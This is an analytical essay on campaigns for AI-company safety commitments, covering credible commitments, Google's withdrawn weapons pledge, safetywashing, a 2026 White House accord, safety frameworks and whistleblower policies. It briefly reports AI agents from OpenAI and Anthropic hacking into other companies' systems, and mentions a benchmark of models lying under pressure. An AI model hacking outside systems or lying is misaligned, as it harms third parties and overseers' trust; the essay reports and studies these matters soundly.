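International relations scholars have studied a similar problem, because states also need to know which of each other's promises and threats are serious. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands, so that backing out became impossible or very damaging to them (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

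Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty that applies only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the threat. They sink costs by spending resources up front, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's game models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

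An AI company sinks costs when it builds a secure data centre or turns down a contract. The spending is evidence of how much the company cares about safety, but it gives the company no new reason to continue, because the money is gone whatever it does next. A company ties its hands when it makes a promise that its staff, customers or the courts would punish it for breaking. The promise affects its later choices, but only as much as the punishment would hurt. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon. A campaigner who treats this year's large safety budget as a promise about next year's makes the same mistake.

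Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two types. In Quek's experiments, all four could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could when the costs were low. Most public promises by AI companies are attempts at tied hands, and for many the cost of breaking the promise is low because much of the audience never noticed it.

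### When a company keeps its word

A simple model shows how the size of the punishment matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company considers nothing but its own interest and can either keep a promise or secretly break it. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise, *L* the loss the company suffers if outsiders expose a breach, and *p* the chance that they detect the breach and other people believe them. Breaking the promise saves *c* and costs *p* × *L* on average, so the company keeps its word when

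*p* × *L* > *c*.

For a promise to publish a policy, let *c* = 1, *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 10. The expected loss from a breach is 9.5, above the cost of 1, so the company publishes. It would still publish if the chance of detection were just over 10%.

For a long pause in training, let *c* = 100, *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 10. The expected loss from breaking the promise is 5, far below *c*, so the company breaks it. Perfect monitoring would only double the expected loss to 10. With detection at 50%, *L* would have to exceed 200 for the company to keep the promise. On these numbers, a campaign would do better to raise *L*, perhaps through legal penalties, or to lower *c* by getting rivals to stop at the same time, than to put all its effort into verifying the pause.

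If *c* is zero or negative, a company would keep the promise anyway out of self-interest, so the promise constrains nothing. A promise therefore constrains a purely self-interested company only if *c* is above zero and below *p* × *L*. The publication promise is a light constraint because its *c* is near the bottom of that range.

### Open withdrawal

The company can also announce that the promise no longer applies. Detection is then certain, but the loss may be much smaller than *L*, because nobody has caught the company in a lie and it can present the change as an update. If *W* is the loss from withdrawing openly, the company keeps its promise only when *c* is lower than both *p* × *L* and *W*.

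Suppose a company would lose 20 by keeping a promise, 50 by being caught breaking it, and 5 by publicly withdrawing it. If outsiders are certain to detect any breach (*p* = 1), the company won't break the promise secretly. It will withdraw it instead, and better monitoring would make no difference. Verifiability protects a commitment against secret breaches but does little to stop a company from publicly withdrawing it, as Anthropic did when it removed its pause promise.

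A campaign can try to raise *W* by demanding a notice period or a contract with an outside body, neither of which the Seoul commitments include. Such a contract may outlast a change of policy.

### What a demand is worth to a campaign

A campaigner also has to consider whether the company will agree. The value of a demand is roughly the chance of winning it, times the chance that the company then keeps its promise, times how much the kept promise reduces danger compared with what would have happened without the demand. The table applies this formula to three demands, again with assumed numbers.

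| Demand | Chance of winning | Chance it is kept | Change if kept | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the whistleblowing policy | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.52 |
| Allow outside testing before each release | 0.30 | 0.70 | 15 | 3.15 |
| Begin a long pause | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

Outside testing ranks first here. Publication can't overtake it on these assumptions, because its value would be only 2 even if both the win and the promise were certain.

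The pause ranks first, with a value of 4, if the chance that the company keeps its promise is 0.2, but last, with a value of 1, if the chance is 0.05. Doubling the assumed change would have the same effect as doubling the chance, and nobody knows the true figure for either. But in the model of a self-interested company, the chance of keeping a promise to pause is zero, so the pause has no value however large its benefits would be. Anyone who ranks it first has to believe that something would change this result, such as a law, a simultaneous halt by rivals or a leadership that would pause out of conviction.

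### Google's weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted from June 2018 to February 2025, long enough to compare the model with what Google did.

The promise followed a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned and thousands signed a petition. Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles with a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue". There it ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google called the principles "concrete standards", but announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". It kept the right to work with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity,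 training, and search and rescue.

Google almost certainly would not have dropped Maven without the revolt, since its sales team had just spent five months competing for the contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Google stood to receive only $15 million over 18 months, but that the sales team expected the work to grow to $250 million a year and to help Google compete for JEDI, a much larger cloud contract.

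Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, in October 2018. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have (Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*). *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reports that Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to a single bidder. The pledge may therefore have cost Google some business even in its first year, but the full $10 billion can't fairly be counted as that cost, because Google had other reasons to leave and might have lost the bid.

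#### The withdrawal

Google removed the whole section on February 4, 2025. Within hours, Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported the change from screenshots of the old page. Google had published a blog post about its updated principles that day, but Bicheno's *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (2025) pointed out that the post did not highlight the removal.

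In its post *Responsible AI*, Google cited global competition for AI leadership and its belief that democracies should lead. It promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google had previously named things it would not do, and the new wording lets it decide case by case instead.

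Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, but Google did not reverse it. By December 2025 the Pentagon had a platform for all its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini models. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* cites a Reuters report that such deals were worth up to $200 million each. The contract includes language against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

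Roughly speaking, the pledge cost Google little money in 2018, and Google dropped it once large contracts were on offer. But their size can't be the whole explanation, because the sales team had hoped for $250 million a year from Maven alone, more than the reported ceiling for the 2026 deal.

Google's other incentives had changed as well. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was doing nothing unusual. Refusing the terms could also now bring a penalty beyond the lost contract. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months.

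Staff also had less power to punish the company. About 4,000 employees signed the petition against Maven, while roughly a thousand had signed the letter against the classified deal by early May 2026. Laura Nolan, who had left Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' leverage and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. In the model's terms, *c* had risen while *L* and *W* had fallen. But much of this evidence dates from 2026, so it explains the classified deal better than the change of wording a year earlier.

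#### What employees then demanded

The April 2026 letter asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. Google signed the deal within hours of its publication.

In May, DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions, a move backed by 98% of voting members in one of them. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they wanted Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, restore the scrapped pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse to work on projects they considered immoral.

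If Google restored the old wording, it could delete the section again. The right to refuse could be more durable. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that union organisers want it in a collective bargaining agreement. A company can't normally rewrite such an agreement by editing a web page. The right may also be easier for a union to pursue. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reports that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. What an employee has to work on is closer to a working condition than the company's choice of customers is.

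The unions had not won recognition by the start of December. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that on November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset". Steinhorn expected a vote soon.

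### Hidden costs, conviction and results

Campaigners rarely know *c*, and the company has reasons to misstate it. During the Maven dispute, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million, while her sales team was expecting $250 million a year. An employee who believed the lower figure would have put the cost of the pledge far lower than the sales team would. A company that wants to refuse a demand has an incentive to exaggerate what it would lose. Campaigners can roughly estimate the true cost from leaked documents and from what rivals earn by doing the same work.

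Companies may also keep promises because their leaders believe in them. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, since the company kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance and then lost military business. Self-interest could also explain part of the decision. When OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal, it faced customer boycotts and staff dissent, and at least one senior employee resigned. Outsiders cannot separate the two motives. The model can include conviction by adding the value leaders place on keeping their word to *p* × *L*. But that value can differ between promises, and Anthropic gave up its pause promise at about the time it was resisting the Pentagon. The value can also disappear when the leadership changes.

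Finally, a promise can require a company to make sacrifices without reducing danger. Maven continued after Google left, and Computer Weekly notes reports that the US military has used it for targeting in the Iran war. Google's departure may have slowed the programme or made it less effective, but there is no good evidence either way. The "change" in the campaigner's formula has to measure what happens to the people at risk, and the company's sacrifice is a poor guide to that when another supplier can take over the work. Getting all the suppliers to refuse the work would do more, but the campaign would have to win that demand at each one.

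## Symbolic concessions and safety-washing

A symbolic concession improves a company's standing without changing its conduct. Sometimes the company ignores its promise, and sometimes it keeps the promise because, in terms of the keep-or-break model, it gives up nothing by doing so.

Sociologists were studying such gaps long before AI companies existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt the offices, plans and procedures that those around them consider proper, because these bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Following the procedures strictly would often interfere with the work, so managers separate them from daily practice and avoid inspecting too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

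In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule but doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule but doesn't achieve the intended result. They expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as outsiders got better at checking whether organisations follow their own rules.

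Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of policy–practice decoupling, because the company had promised to explain outsiders' role in its testing and for months did not. OpenAI's o1 is closer to means–ends decoupling, because outsiders tested a near-final version and their results could not fully show how the released one would behave. Closer monitoring would help with a lapse like Google's, but with o1 a campaign would need a better demand, such as a test of the version that customers will use.

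### Two meanings of "safetywashing"

Safety-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing, usually refers to public relations that present a company or its work as safer than the company's conduct warrants.

Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the word a technical meaning in *Safetywashing*, which examines whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety. They ran dozens of language models through ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, combined each model's results into one capability score, and calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. The rankings matched closely for many benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and report its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety, without having done any safety work. But on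 a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

Users can still benefit when a safety score rises with capability. The model may repeat fewer falsehoods, for instance. Ren's group asked whether safety research had contributed anything beyond what ordinary progress would bring, and recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability.

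Ren and another group of colleagues followed this up in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so the benchmark measures something that scale alone doesn't improve. If campaigners demand better scores on a benchmark that does track capability, a company can comply by releasing its next model.

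### Do symbolic wins do harm?

Some campaigners would rather win nothing than win a symbolic concession. Their argument has four premises:

1. The concession earns the company credit with the public, officials or investors.
2. Supporters and journalists conclude that the company is dealing with the problem and turn to something else.
3. With less pressure on them, legislators drop or weaken a law they would otherwise have passed.
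4. That law would have reduced danger by more than the concession does.

Good evidence from other fields supports the first premise. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied large American companies that announced new plans to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Investors responded well to the announcements even when the companies did not then use the plans.

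Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) tested something close to the second and third premises in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, and told some of them about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. But the experiments measured what people wanted and did not show that a legislature had dropped a bill as a result.

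The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because it depends on a law that nobody passed. A campaign has partial control over the second, because it can accept a concession and still tell its supporters that the company has done very little.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue in *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013) that when managers announce corporate social responsibility (CSR) ideals that their company does not yet live up to, the talk can itself stimulate improvement. Critics can quote the ideals as a standard. Employees who want change can present it as company policy rather than their own opinion, and managers who have repeated the promise in public find it awkward to disown.

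Critics have cited Google's own promises against it. PauseAI cited the Seoul commitments, and DeepMind staff cited the deleted weapons pledge. But the pledge did not stop the classified Pentagon deal, so insiders may get only a standard for criticism from such promises.

#### Evidence from other industries

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) examined Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, between 1988 and 2001, when it did not require outside certification. The study compared 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, correcting statistically for firms' choice of whether to join. Plants whose owners had joined raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average relative to comparable plants whose owners had not. The result suggests that firms can substitute membership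 for effort, though it can't show what a programme with independent checks would have done.

In *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct*, Niklas Egels-Zandén (2014) studied a few Chinese toy factories that had mostly ignored their foreign customers' labour codes in 2004. When he returned in 2009, they had brought much of their practice into line with the codes. This is how aspirational talk should work, but the study is small and the factories' customers could take their orders elsewhere.

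The form of a promise also matters. Frederik Dahlmann, Layla Branicki and Stephen Brammer (2019), in *Managing Carbon Aspirations*, examined corporate climate targets across a large international sample and found no overall effect on emissions. But companies cut emissions significantly when their targets were ambitious, had longer time frames and called for absolute reductions. This is a correlation, so companies that already planned to cut may simply have chosen tougher targets. Even then, campaigners could learn something about a company's intentions from how its target is worded.

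Outside enforcement also seems to help. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used records from American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). Sites were more likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record.

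These studies don't support a general rule that symbolic wins do harm, but they suggest that a campaign makes a bad trade if it stops pushing for a law in exchange for a promise that no one checks.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems.

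Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The companies promised four layers of controls. On December 3, officials met the signatories and set dates for the controls, according to a White House statement cited in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

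| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | The announcement, but not the standards unless the company publishes them |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and fix any problems | December 31, 2026 | Whether the company says it has a team |
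| Outside auditor or evaluator | Work with one to assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | The auditor's identity, if the company names it |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim to" meet by January 31, 2027 | Whether the company says the committee met |

None of the four layers obliges a company to publish what its auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories agreed to develop standards among themselves. Companies therefore mostly report on themselves, and the auditor each company hires reports to that company's board.

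Twelve days before the signing, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attacked a similar proposal by Amodei to embed evaluators in AI companies. Karpf argued that bank supervisors work because the government requires them, and that without that legal force, monitors end up captured, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was by Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The risk of capture through money also applies to the accord. But the law already required Enron, as a listed company, to have its accounts audited, so the case also shows that requiring audits by law doesn't make auditors independent if the client chooses and pays them.

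An internal team can find problems, but executives can ignore its warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

#### What the accord changed

Some of the accord was not new. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in mid-September Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would do the same. For those two companies, hiring an outside evaluator adds little to what they had already promised. The accord may require more of the other companies, which had not joined that pledge, according to the same report.

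The government followed up on October 4, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*), so the report is due around mid-February 2027.

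The dates set on December 3 were the first official deadlines under the accord. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting did make it easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has an auditor. However, the White House statement described only what the companies would do next, so in early December the accord had produced a task force and a timetable but no demonstrated change in how any of the six companies handles its models.

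#### Did it forestall regulation?

The accord earned the companies credit. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility", and Zuckerberg wrote that it should "give people more confidence" in the technology.

It is much harder to argue that the accord stopped a law. By mid-September, Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* described even narrow attempts at regulation failing in Congress. On September 16, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bid to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Hours before the ceremony, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan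 bill before the election. This stall came before the accord, so the accord can't have caused it, though it may have made inaction more comfortable afterwards. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared beside Trump and the executives that day and offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Critics can also use the text. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and if there is another break-in, anyone can quote that line to the executive who signed it. The companies also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A legislator who proposes those steps can point out that six companies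 have already agreed to them.

### Signs of a symbolic offer

A campaign usually has to respond to an offer before it can see any results. None of these signs proves that an offer is empty, but each gives the campaign a reason to ask for more:

- The company can't name anything it will start, stop or delay as a result. It may already be doing what it offers, as with the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised before the accord.
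- No manager loses money, time or authority. If the staff who run product launches have no objection to a new safety rule, it probably won't delay a launch.
- The main verb describes an effort, such as "aim to" or "work toward", so the company can keep the promise without achieving anything.
- The company chooses the checker, pays it and controls whether it can publish.
- The company has broken similar promises. Short and Toffel's results suggest giving such a company less benefit of the doubt.
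- The offer comes shortly before a vote, a hearing or a share sale, and the company wants public praise or an end to the campaign in return.
- The company turns down a cheap addition that would make the promise checkable. A campaign offered an outside audit could ask for the auditor's name and a one-page public summary by a fixed date. Confidentiality might justify leaving some findings out of the summary, but it is a weak reason for keeping the auditor's name secret.

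## Demands to publish safety frameworks and whistleblower policies

Campaigners have asked AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and their internal policy for staff who want to report a danger. How far either document constrains a company depends on what it contains and on whether the company follows it when no outsider is checking.

### What a full framework contains

In a full framework, a company sets out:

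- its risk thresholds, meaning the abilities at which a model needs stronger protection;
- the tests for those abilities, and how often it runs them;
- the safeguards it will have in place at each threshold;
- who decides whether a model may go ahead, and who can overrule them;
- how it may amend the framework.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of revisions to its framework, the RSP, which includes examples of what can go wrong with most of these parts. One of the company's thresholds is for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which Anthropic described in February 2026 as fitting two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities as a whole were advancing twice as fast or only that researchers were twice as productive. They could catch the ambiguity only because the text was public. Five weeks later Anthropic revised the wording to confirm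 that it meant the overall advance in AI abilities. That threshold is probably harder to reach than doubled researcher productivity, because computing power also limits progress, though Anthropic says the edit did not significantly change the policy.

Tests can be too weak to show that a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of testing three days after the three-month limit. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Even careful tests may leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one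 for AI research, it acknowledged that such decisions were becoming harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like.

Readers of a developer's safeguards have to distinguish commitments from plans. In 2024 Anthropic described at length the protections it was preparing for more dangerous models, including filters on requests and answers, and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to model weights. It called these descriptions "non-binding", so a campaign would have been wrong to count them as commitments.

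The rules for amending a framework matter because a company can drop a threshold as a model approaches it. OpenAI had said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk, but it changed that policy when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), some experts welcomed the update for its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned.

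### How graders rate the frameworks

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published a safety framework. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Seven reviewers gave each company a letter grade in six areas. For frameworks, they considered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Each reviewer chose how to weight these factors, and the institute averaged the results.

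| Company | Published a framework? | Grade for frameworks | What the institute recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | Replace qualitative thresholds with numbers; reverse the weakening of its pause promise |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | End leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | Settle who can halt a release; add an independent audit |
| Meta | Yes | C- | Make thresholds measurable; set up audits |
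| xAI | Yes | D | Tie thresholds to release decisions |
| Z.ai | No | D- | Publish a full framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | Publish a full framework |
| DeepSeek | No | F | Publish a full framework |
| Mistral | Not a full one | F | Publish a full framework |

xAI has published a framework and still scored only one step above two companies that have not. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so in practice its thresholds bind nobody.

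The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's B- reflects agreement or a wide split. The institute also has its own demands, and when it grades information sharing, it counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to WIN, one reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also backed the campaign for published whistleblowing policies. Neither the survey nor the statement is among the indicators for frameworks, but a company with a low overall grade could fairly cite them in disputing that grade.

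Graders disagree most about companies that publish no framework. The Midas Project's 2025 report card apparently failed them all, but the institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, largely because of the Chinese regulations they work under. The ranking of the top companies also depends on what the grader counts. OpenAI came ahead of Anthropic when Wang and colleagues scored disclosure under the White House commitments, but behind it here. Graders agree more that the published frameworks are vague. Stelling and colleagues found this in the twelve frameworks they read in 2025, and a year later the institute still wanted measurable thresholds from the four highest-ranked companies.

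Mistral rejects the comparison, telling AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify, while several of its competitors keep theirs on their own servers. The objection is reasonable for some criteria, since a company can't filter requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer. But it is a poor reason to have no thresholds or tests, because a company can't recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous.

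Axios reported that the reviewers described the weakened pause promises at the four leading companies as "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined frameworks across the industry. Publishing frameworks lets outsiders compare the old text with the new, even though it does not prevent such changes.

### Cognition: asking for a framework without defining one

In 2024, the Midas Project called on Cognition to release "an industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy". It ran a petition and asked volunteers to email and call particular stakeholders. Cognition was small by the industry's standards but already valued at $2 billion. The Midas Project's founder said the group did not plan to let up until it won.

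The acceptable use policy that Cognition offered instead binds its customers. It doesn't commit Cognition to testing Devin for anything before a new release.

The phrase "industry-standard" was part of the trouble. The best-known frameworks came from companies that trained large models themselves, and Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so it could have argued that no standard existed for a business like its own. The Midas Project could instead have asked Cognition for tests of what Devin can do that the underlying model can't do alone, and for the name of the person who approves each release. Cognition might still have refused, but it would have had a harder time offering rules for customers as an answer.

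### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

The demand for whistleblowing policies grew out of a scandal in May 2024 over OpenAI's treatment of departing employees. To keep their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), they had to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. These terms could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced them, because anyone who refused to sign risked losing a large part of their past pay. OpenAI has since dropped the requirement, according to The Information.

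In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They argued that people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable to the public. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

The next month, in a further complaint, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators. Their letter said the agreements also made workers give up their right to whistleblower payments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post report. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from talking to regulators.

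In October 2024, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, telling staff that they had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). The publication Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees to staff who did. It also objected that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

### The campaign for published policies

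AIWI's July 2025 campaign asked for less than the "Right to Warn" signatories did. Its Level 1 demand covered only policies that companies already had, and its Level 2 demand, which concerned outcomes, was a goal for later.

In practice, a company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy. AIWI lists timelines for investigations, an appeal process, guarantees of independence and a clear statement that staff can enforce their rights under the policy, but only as examples of what a company might include. It gave OpenAI credit for Level 1 based on the three-page policy from 2024, which had no commitments on when staff would hear back.

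The companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records xAI's explanation that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". That doesn't explain much, since someone considering a job at xAI would want to read the policy first, and the public has an interest in whether employees can safely report a danger. Publication does require staff to review the text before release, and critics may misread it.

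By the end of January 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblower policy. In December 2025, AIWI reported that the other four targets, including Mistral, had published only fragments of theirs or nothing at all.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the RSP anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI reviewed the policy in December 2025. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. Research partners also seem able to use the channel. This sends reports to someone who knows the RSP well, but it also means one executive hears complaints about a policy he is responsible for. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be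 a breach.

OpenAI's policy, revised in 2026, is much broader. It covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and concerns ranging from fraud to unsafe models. But the policy handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently, and the difference matters most for the dangers campaigners worry about (OpenAI, 2026).

If an engineer at OpenAI reports a colleague for fraud, OpenAI acknowledges the report, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and the engineer normally gets an update within 30 days. If the engineer instead reports that a launch did not comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists this as an example of an AI safety concern. The compliance team works with experts to review whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that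 the company made a legitimate business decision. OpenAI promises to tell the engineer when the review is over but sets no deadline, and it states that the review is not a formal investigation.

OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who knows that a test did not happen might therefore get an investigation by alleging that someone broke the rules on purpose, but that is much harder to know. There is a case for handling other safety concerns through a lighter process, since many are disagreements about risk, which an investigator can't settle by interviewing people. But whether a launch team followed the Preparedness Framework is often a question of fact.

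OpenAI lets staff go to outside authorities, including the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first, and promises not to retaliate. It lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. In an appendix for the European Union, it acknowledges that the law there protects, in limited circumstances, people who go public.

### What publication can't show

Publication made it possible to find these gaps. AIWI could send OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 policy because the text was online, and it can't do the same for Google DeepMind. But much of what campaigners want to know isn't in the policy.

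A published whistleblower policy doesn't show whether employees use it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that many did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually distrustful. Even so, a reporting channel won't uncover much wrongdoing if employees are afraid to ask about it.

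A whistleblowing policy also doesn't show how a company treats people who speak up. The Future of Life Institute thought Meta's policy was reasonably good, but found that Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer describes how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. Her case did not concern AI safety, but it could discourage AI staff at Meta from speaking up.

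AIWI cites SEC figures to show that internal reporting can be risky. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised their concerns inside the company, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. The figures suggest that following a company's procedure doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation. They don't prove that reporting internally makes retaliation more likely, because the two groups are different and most people try internal channels first.

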